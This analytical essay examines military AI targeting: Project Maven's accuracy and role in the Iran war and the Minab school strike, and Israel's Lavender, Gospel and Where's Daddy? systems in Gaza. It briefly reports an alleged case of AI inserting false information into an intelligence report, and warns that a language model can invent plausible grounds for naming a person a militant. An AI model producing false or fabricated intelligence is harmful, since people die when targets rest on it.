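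Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, proposed using AI to go through the video. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The program put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The result persuaded Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, to approve the project in April 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main contractor.

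The first models drew a box around each object they recognised, such as a person, a vehicle or a building, and labelled it. The engineers wanted to alert analysts as soon as something of interest appeared, so that nobody had to watch footage of an empty road. The analysts still had to work out what the object was doing there, because the models would label both a farmer walking home and a man who had just buried a bomb "person", without indicating which of them was hostile.

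A model of this kind might have labelled everything correctly in Kabul in August 2021, and the observers could still have decided that the containers held explosives. Detection is more useful when someone new arrives near a target. According to an anecdote in *Point, click, destroy*, a shepherd once walked into view just before a drone strike, and the analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. Maven detected him in less than a second when the team tested it on the same video. One clip can't show how often the software misses people or mistakes animals for them.

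### How accurate is it?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven correctly identified roughly 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

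An army might still sensibly use a program that is less accurate than its analysts. If 1,000 military vehicles pass under the cameras in a week and the analysts have time to watch a tenth of the footage, they would see 100 vehicles and recognise 84. A program that watched all the footage would recognise 600, and perhaps nearly 300 even in a week of bad weather.

But the 60 per cent figure does not separate misses from false alarms. If the program overlooked the other 400 vehicles, the army would be no worse off than if nobody had watched the video. If it also labelled several hundred buses as troop carriers, someone would have to catch those errors before anyone fired. The figures also compare the software with people, but in practice an analyst checks the software's labels. There seems to be no public figure for how accurate the two are together.

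These numbers are out of date because the models have changed a great deal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes soldiers noticing that an algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted and working with the developers to improve it. Stanley wrote in May 2026 that advanced AI can sift through data "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but he gave no percentage, and no newer public accuracy figure seems to exist. When reporters asked how Maven had performed in the war with Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

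### From boxes to strike orders

The 18th Airborne Corps first tried out the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The system put the boxes on a map with everything else a targeting staff uses. That first test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it, and Stanley counted more than 50,000 users that May.

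The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. It is a decision-support system, so in principle people make the decisions. Public demonstrations and the accounts by CSIS and Probasco give a fairly clear idea of which ones:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
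| Detection | Puts a yellow box around a possible target | Reviews the label and confirms or corrects it |
| Nomination | Moves the detection into a targeting workflow | Selects it as a target; staff filter out unlawful ones |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks available aircraft or guns, using time, distance and fuel | Compares the options and picks one |
| Approval | Sends the request to the people who must approve it | Approves or refuses |
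| Strike | Passes on the order | Orders the strike |
| Assessment | Shows live video and stores the damage reports | Judges the result |

An officer who used all of these hand-over points conscientiously would have several chances to stop a mistake. But the public descriptions do not specify how long an analyst must look at a detection, or what he must consult besides the picture. He can confirm in a moment that a box contains a truck, but finding out whose truck it is could take days, and he may assume that somebody at a later step will do it.

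Besides drawing boxes around objects, Maven can now use large language models to look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. The model used during the war with Iran was Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that commanders used the system in Iran to generate and rank targets. An officer using it this way may start from a list rather than from an object he has noticed himself.

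CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. This may be true, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing, not rigour.

### Twenty people and two thousand

According to Probasco's study, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller cell did this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022.

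The comparison counts only the people in the two cells, not the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. It also compares an exercise with a war. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so it could not show how often the team would have mistaken a civilian for a fighter. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, but says the corps's commander judged progress by targeting efficiency.

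Much of the reduction in staff probably came from clerical work. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said that before such software, people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was roughly true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. If software did all the gathering, 20 people analysing full-time would do a third as much human analysis for the same number of targets. Whether that matters depends on how good the 2003 analysis was and how much of it the software replaces, and the exercise measured neither.

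Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to reject targets as well as to choose them. If the same 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

Other versions of the claim have since appeared. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, said on a podcast that the system let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to a Hvylya report citing The Economist. That is a much smaller saving than the earlier claim of a hundredth, which was for a different task. Tech Brew applied the figure of 20 people to the war in Iran, but nobody seems to have published a count for that war.

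Using fewer people to strike more targets can also lead to more mistakes, even if the software is at least as accurate as the staff it replaced. At a hypothetical error rate of 1 per cent, a force that strikes 100 targets will hit one wrong target, and a force that strikes 13,000 will hit 130. US forces had struck about 13,000 targets in Iran by May 2026.

### Strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 2 February 2024, after a drone attack by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that Maven's object-detection algorithms had helped narrow down the targets and that people checked the software's output. The enemy was partly irregular, as in counterinsurgency. But the targets Central Command listed were facilities, such as operations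 centres and stores of rockets and drones, so the software's task was to find objects.

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that both American and Israeli forces were using Maven. After three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with helping to choose weapons as well as targets.

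Stanley told Congress that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been describing two different steps, but he does not define them, and neither claim is evidence that the targets were correct.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Bloomberg. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

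The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters and agree on the main points. The military preliminarily found in March that the United States had carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the database that US officers used for targeting still listed it as military. For years, satellite images had shown walls separating the site from the base, along with its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. Officers at Central Command drew up the coordinates from the old data, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing the New York Times.

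An analyst had noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained.

The missiles hit the building in the file, but the file was wrong. The mistake resembles a correct fingerprint match to someone whom analysts should never have put on a watchlist. A model that detects buildings would not have caught the error, because the target was a building. Software that compared old and new images might have caught it, and Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed something similar in 2022 for changes around a target.

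AI's contribution is much less certain. Officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's account of the investigation, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

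According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Bloomberg's officials instead describe people who waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be right if the alerts were in one program and the officers were relying on another. A new alert would help the officers Bloomberg describes, but staff who ignored existing alerts would need a different remedy.

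EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. No published evidence shows that software chose the school by itself, and outdated data could have led to the same strike without any AI.

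Other human decisions also raised the risk. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and they also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a Pentagon programme begun in 2022 had called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

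The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Advisers to the defence secretary have told staff they intend to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it.

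### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon says that people make every lethal decision. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs Central Command, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

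Critics mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but they argue that the speed Cooper describes undermines human control, because a person who has only seconds can do little more than agree. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the current approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

The first day in Iran seems to support them, since 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But many of those targets must have been fixed sites that planners had listed long before, and several officers could have reviewed different targets at the same time. The Minab site had been in the database for years, so there had been plenty of time to check it. The officers who drew up the strike either ran out of time to check it or did not think they needed to. Slowing the last step would have helped only if someone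 had used the extra minutes to look at a recent picture.

So Hegseth's statement could be true of Minab even if a person approved the strike believing that the building was a barracks. Corn suggests a better test, which is whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. A commander can pass that test only if he or his advisers know where the information came from and how old it is.

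Congress has had trouble finding out how the military uses AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes one member complaining that there is no clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations, while another, Rob Wittman, was confident that a human was in the loop. The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about the erosion of meaningful human control. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting might move faster than people can verify it. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, research institutes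 and a university, and the witness list named nobody speaking for the Pentagon.

Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate Minab and a second case, in which US forces called off an interception after AI allegedly put false information into an intelligence report. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. The second case is worth understanding because somebody may have caught the error in time.

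### What a war between states can show

Iran is a state with bases, ships and missile launchers, and US forces attacked it mostly from a distance. Finding a launcher is largely a matter of recognising an object, which Maven's models learned to do. In counterinsurgency, the models can recognise a person easily enough, but it is harder to tell whether that person is an insurgent or a civilian. The record of 13,000 strikes in Iran is almost no evidence of whether Maven can help with that.

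The time pressure was also unusual. Counterinsurgents may spend weeks on one suspect, and few will ever face a thousand targets in a day. An officer investigating one suspect could use the same software to bring together reports held in separate offices, such as the 2019 note about the school. That might be the software's most valuable use against insurgents, and it would not require faster strikes.

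The outdated record is the part of the Minab case that applies most directly to counterinsurgency. The school stayed on file as a military site for years, although satellite images showed its playground. No comparable visible sign shows that a man has left an armed group or never belonged to one. If an analyst lists him as a militant and the software adds his house, car and contacts to the map, every later user will see a consistent picture built on that first entry. Someone would have to check whether that entry was ever true, and the workflow shown in Maven's public demonstrations has no separate step for this.

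## Lists of suspected militants in Gaza: Lavender and Gospel

Officers had the Minab school on file as a military site years before the strike, so software did not have to add it. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software also made many of the initial entries, which listed people as suspected militants.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. The attackers also took about 250 hostages. Israel then began bombing Gaza, where its military says Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters among some 2.3 million residents. Most of what the public knows about the programs called Gospel and Lavender comes from unnamed officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham, and from the military's replies. Abraham writes for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local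 Call. The officers and the military agree that the programs exist but disagree about how much people checked before a strike.

### Buildings, people and homes

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The fullest public account from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, describes a tool that combines many datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. The military first used it in an operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said that Israel had previously produced 50 proposed targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day, according to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026).

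But if the number of proposals rises that fast, each one gets less attention unless the number of analysts rises as fast. In an extract reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a former member of the military's target division described working from a checklist with "no time to delve deep into the target". He said his superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated.

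Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender program gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It learns the characteristics of known members and looks for them in everybody else. In Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, an interview about their legal study of Lavender, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls this method positive-unlabeled learning. The developers have examples of militants and many people whose status is unknown, but no set of confirmed civilians, a problem the NSA also had in its search for couriers.

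The characteristics Lavender uses are not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests characteristics that a similar machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender. If Lavender uses these characteristics, the war would have made them less informative, because people who flee bombing change address and borrow phones.

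A third program, Where's Daddy?, signals when a listed person has come home.

### One name from score to strike

The officers' testimony is detailed enough to trace how a name was handled in the first weeks of the war. The man in this example is invented, but the steps come from the people who spoke to Abraham unless another source is cited.

If a mechanic uses a phone that once belonged to his cousin, a Hamas fighter, Lavender may connect the phone with the cousin's contacts and give the mechanic a high score. He becomes a target if his score is above a threshold, which officers set and sometimes changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B said that on days when the list ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold could make the mechanic a target even if he had done nothing new since the day before.

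An officer then checks that the mechanic is male, for instance by listening to his voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list is probably a mistake. The mechanic passes, and nobody has to find out why Lavender scored him highly or read the intelligence behind the score.

Next, someone adds him to the tracking programs, which link him to his family's house. Fairly junior officers could do this. One said he had added about 1,200 people in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. When the mechanic appears to be at home, Where's Daddy? alerts a targeting officer. Soldiers in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, also describe listening through children's phones to confirm that a father was home, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'*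 (2026).

The film's title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, which the officer must consider next. Software gives a rough estimate of how many civilians are in the house. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so an estimate of nine would not stop the strike. Since the mechanic is supposedly junior and lives in a low building, the planners use an unguided bomb, which is cheap and destroys the whole house. If he had lived in a high-rise, they would probably have left him alone rather than use a more expensive bomb.

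The target may leave home again before the bomb falls. Abraham reports several strikes that went ahead with the target absent because officers had not checked in real time whether he was there. According to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), a soldier in *NAZA* recalled a father who had gone out without his phone and whose two young daughters died at home.

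If the mechanic is killed, the military may count his death as a success. The Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, summarising a later +972 investigation, reports that when the army killed someone whom software had marked, it recorded that person as a "terrorist".

In this account, people set the threshold, listen to a voice, add a name, choose a bomb and approve the strike, but none of them decides whether the mechanic is a fighter.

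### The sample that found 90 per cent

The officers said that the army approved this way of using Lavender about two weeks into the war. Until then it had been an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas.

According to B., Lavender's list reached 37,000 names at its peak. If 10 per cent were wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Even if the checkers made no mistakes, this figure is somewhat uncertain because they checked only a sample. If the sample had 300 names, for example, the true number could easily be between about 2,500 and 5,000.

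A precision of 90 per cent looks far better than what the NSA could expect in Pakistan, largely because militants were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. If 3,700 harmless people out of roughly 2.3 million were on the list, the false alarm rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.18 per cent of the NSA's first random forest.

The bigger doubt is whether the checkers counted only fighters as correct identifications. Hamas also ran the government and employed police officers and rescue workers, so a person could be affiliated with it without fighting for it. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have marked a listed rescue worker as a correct identification, and the share of non-fighters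 on the list could have been well above 10 per cent.

The result also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. If 30,000 people were above it and 90 per cent were militants, the list would contain 3,000 non-militants. If officers then lowered the threshold and added 7,000 people, only half of them militants, the list would contain 6,500 non-militants and its precision would fall to 82 per cent. Something like this seems to have happened, since B. said that the machine began to list police and civil defence staff when the army defined an operative more broadly.

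An interviewee in the film *NAZA* gives different figures, saying that Lavender attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members with an error rate of 15 per cent, according to The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*. That would mean 9,000 to 10,500 wrongly attributed numbers. These figures may be consistent with the earlier testimony, since one person may have several phones and the threshold changed over time. But the newspaper criticises the film for omitting most interviewees' roles and the dates of the events they describe, and nobody can reconcile the two sets of figures without those details.

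### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At that pace, one officer would need about 206 hours to review all 37,000 names, and a team of 20 would need just over ten hours. If each name took one working day, as in the example of the NSA's list, the same team would need more than seven years. To investigate every suspect individually and still attack within weeks, an army would have needed thousands of analysts or a much shorter list.

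TRT Haber gives 20 seconds as the military's average, but B. was describing his own practice at one stage of the process, before the examination of collateral damage. He said that officers had checked more thoroughly at first. Abraham's other sources support B.'s main point that confirming the target's sex was the only check the army required before bombing the homes of junior suspects. But there seem to be no published records of how long reviews took, and the military gives no figure of its own.

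What the officer checked for matters more than how long the check took. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice could reveal that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to another man, so an officer who spent an hour on the same check would still have approved the mechanic as a target.

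Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in a war there is no time to build a case against everyone and that a junior militant does not justify the effort a commander does. This is almost the reverse of Michael Schmitt's view that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. Lack of time is also a weaker argument for attacking a man asleep at home than one who is shooting. The army could often have waited a day to look at the evidence, because the method relied on him coming home again.

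### The military's answer

The Israeli military says it is "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, in a statement quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The IDF's longer account says that the database organises information about members of armed groups, that staff regularly update and verify it, and that it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. The account also says that an entry in Lavender or a suggestion from Gospel can't be the only basis for identifying a target.

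Under the procedure the military describes, a trained analyst must identify every target, independently examine any suggestion from Gospel and consult further sources where relevant. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals and considering the law. The military says the tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes.

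The Israeli military also says that each strike requires its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, and that its rules forbid strikes on whole categories of people without one. In a rebuttal of *NAZA* in October 2026, it denied that 20 civilian deaths were automatically acceptable in a strike on a junior militant, or 200 in a strike on a senior commander. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports that the military says its reviews have led it to change plans, use different weapons and cancel strikes.

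| Step | Officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Lavender's score exceeds the threshold | An analyst identifies the target, using Lavender as an aid |
| Check | An officer confirms that a junior suspect is male | The analyst examines the intelligence and an authorised officer approves |
| Civilian harm | One limit applies to all junior suspects | Staff assess each strike separately |
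| Decision to strike | Permission follows if the estimate is within the limit | A commander weighs military, legal and humanitarian considerations |

Some of these statements are compatible, because the military mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. B. examined each name individually, though for only 20 seconds, and a voice check means that Lavender's score was not literally the sole basis for a strike. A rule requiring an "independent examination" does not by itself show how thorough the examinations were.

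The two accounts of civilian casualty limits may also differ less than they appear to. GreatReporter reports that the military acknowledges numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. It also cites an investigation, based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, which found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. If those officers seriously weighed each case, the limit only determined who reviewed a proposed strike, but if they approved every strike within the limit, it amounted to permission in advance.

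Abraham's sources also describe a general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence, which the military's procedure would forbid.

The military argues that the intelligence staff in the film *NAZA* saw only the early stages of planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. This is a good reason to be cautious about the film's most extreme claim, that someone approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians, which the military denies outright. The Times of Israel found that the subtitles made a speaker's words, "There was an approval of, like, 500 for a single person", more definite. But the objection does little to weaken the testimony about Lavender, because identifying targets is one of those early stages and the intelligence staff did it themselves. The film-makers also say that their sources included people who took part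 in final authorisations.

### Records that could settle the dispute

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the military's systems. An investigator with that access would not need to rely on anyone's memory. The most direct evidence would be computer logs from October and November 2023, if the systems kept them, showing which reports an analyst opened before approving a name and how long each one was open.

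If one name in ten was wrong and analysts examined the evidence properly, they should have rejected about 10 per cent of the names. A rejection rate close to zero would strongly support the officers' account, and so would a higher rate if nearly all the rejected names belonged to women.

The investigator would also want any written order approving Lavender's wider use and the records of the sample check, including the definition of a Hamas operative used in the check. The strike files should contain reasons for accepting the expected civilian deaths. If hundreds of files for junior suspects contained no reason except that the expected deaths were under the limit, it would be hard to argue that a commander had assessed each strike.

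Finally, a fair test would take a random sample of strikes on junior suspects and establish from relatives, employers and Hamas's own records whether each target had been a fighter. The military's casualty records can't show this if the military counts every listed man as a terrorist. The military told JNS that it had reviewed hundreds of incidents during the war, whereas TRT Haber, again relaying +972, puts the number of cases examined by August 2026 at about 150. The two figures may cover different kinds of review. Both are small compared with the 15,000 targets the military said it had hit in the first 35 days, and neither set of cases is a random sample.

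### What the software did and what people chose

Even if the officers' testimony is entirely true, people rather than Lavender decided to bomb families. People chose to target all members of Hamas's military wing at home, a method the army had previously reserved for a few senior commanders. They also set the threshold, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths, chose unguided bombs and dropped the requirement to look at the evidence.

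A rough calculation suggests how much these choices mattered. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombed 1,000 such houses and 10 per cent of the targets were wrongly identified, it would kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians, including the 100 wrongly identified men. With perfect software, it would bomb only the 900 correct houses and kill 9,000 civilians, about 11 per cent fewer. If it kept the faulty software but attacked the same 1,000 men when nobody else was near, it would kill 100 civilians. Such attacks would be harder to arrange and some of the men would escape, but the decision to strike homes would still account for far more deaths than Lavender's mistakes.

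B. said that when the army cut the limit from 15 civilians to five, attacks became very difficult because the target's whole family was often at home. The limit later went up again. If he is right, changing the limit greatly affected how many people the army could bomb, whatever the software recommended.

The software still mattered because it supplied the names. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior members of Hamas and did not know who they were. In earlier wars, officers had pursued a few dozen senior targets, and for each one they cross-checked evidence, found his home and established when he was there. Without Lavender and the tracking programs, the army could have adopted the same permissive rules and soon run out of people to apply them to. The software may therefore have added to the death toll mainly by making more strikes possible.

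B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that "the machine did it coldly". This is a serious argument, since grief and fear distort judgement, as the Kabul strike suggests. But the people who controlled Lavender's settings had been through the same attack. B. also recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and the threshold was lowered when there were too few. Consistent scoring offers little protection if angry people can choose the score at which they attack.

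It is unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that it took place only in the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. But other officers said the army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks into the war, and one said its full list entered the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops went in. If E. is right, most of the strikes on junior militants came before the army relied fully on Lavender, and the program's share of the deaths was smaller than the headlines suggest. The officers agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers.

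### Casualty figures

Overall death tolls are weak evidence of Lavender's effects, because they include deaths from ground fighting, strikes on buildings proposed by Gospel and attacks that involved neither program. They can help show whether the bombing hit families. Abraham cites United Nations figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. This is consistent with a policy of bombing homes at night.

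More than 73,000 people had been killed by the time of the film's release, according to Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs and which does not separate fighters from civilians. The Israeli military believes the total is largely accurate. The Times of Israel reports that senior officers estimate two or three civilian deaths for each militant, which would mean that civilians make up 67 to 75 per cent of the dead. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, in August 2025 the Guardian used the military's data to reach a higher figure of 83 per cent. That is nearly five civilians for each fighter. The military rejected the analysis.

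If the army sometimes recorded wrongly identified men as terrorists, any count that relies on its data would overstate the number of militants, and the true share of civilians could be higher than either estimate.

### The legal dispute

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used by the Israeli military and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which creates a risk of unlawful attacks on civilians. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of armed conflict.

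The two sides agree on much of the law. The military's own procedure allows attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people taking a direct part in hostilities, so a police officer or rescue worker who fits neither category is not a lawful target under Israeli rules either. The military also accepts that its officers must judge proportionality separately for each strike. If they applied one limit to every junior suspect without weighing anything else, they broke that rule.

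Lavender's 90 per cent chance of being right is an average for the list. The mechanic's own file might show that he had recently acquired his cousin's phone, which would make him much less likely to be a fighter. The law does not require certainty, and a commander might argue that 90 per cent is reasonable. But the duty to take feasible precautions includes verifying the target, so an officer who could have opened the file can't rely only on the program's average performance. The military can reply that checking thousands of files was not feasible, but that was partly because it decided to pursue all those people at once.

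### A language model trained on phone calls

Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. One source said the training data totaled about 100 billion words of Arabic. The unit wanted everyday speech because existing models handled formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the military had begun to use it.

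Officers would be able to ask it about a particular person, such as whether he had ever met a certain suspect. That could be better than a score alone. An analyst reviewing the mechanic might ask when he got his phone and find the answer in seconds. But these models also invent plausible answers, as Ori Goshen, whose company's employees worked on the project as reservists, acknowledged. A fluent paragraph explaining why the mechanic is a militant may be harder to doubt than a score of 85. To check the explanation, the analyst would have to open the original recordings behind each statement, which again takes time.

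Israel already uses smaller language models in the West Bank. Intelligence sources told +972 that these models search intercepts for people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers, and that they have led to many more arrests. One source said a division commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. Israel can hold people there without charge for renewable six-month terms, so a vague suspicion may be enough to detain someone. Officers can meet an arrest quota by accepting weaker evidence, much as they could meet the demand for more names in Gaza. The military did not answer specific questions, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

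Microsoft supplied some of the computing capacity needed to store so many recordings. The Nation's *The Clarion Call of “NAZA”* describes the company's cloud capturing "millions of hours" of Gazans' private calls every day. That seems too high, since even two million hours would mean nearly an hour of recorded calls a day for every resident, including infants. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported on the stored calls. A supplier can make mass surveillance harder by withdrawing services, but it has no say in how carefully an officer reviews a name.

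### Will other armies copy it?

In *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Muhanad Seloom of the Doha Institute for Graduate Studies thinks the approach will probably spread because Israel exports arms and cooperates closely with the United States, and because every modern army is under pressure to process more data faster. He does not want a ban, and he accepts that software could reduce errors if the rules of engagement were strict and the software's assumptions were sound. He blames permissive rules for much of the harm in Gaza.

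To support this argument, he notes that Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, which relied on human targeting, also killed many civilians. By his figures, civilians were about 55 per cent of the Palestinians killed in 2008 and 2009 and 65 per cent in 2014, both lower than the Israeli military's own estimate for the recent war. The wars were too different for this comparison to show that software raised the civilian share of deaths, but it provides no evidence that software lowered it.

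Few armies could copy the system exactly. According to Rehak, Israel has data on Gaza's residents, including phone locations, payments, video and family relationships, because it controls the territory. A force sent abroad would rarely know as much about a whole population.

An army that acquired such software would still have to choose its own rules on civilian deaths. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, said in 2021 that low-level commanders could typically accept no civilian deaths. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. Under those rules, a list like Lavender's would have led to very few attacks on family homes.

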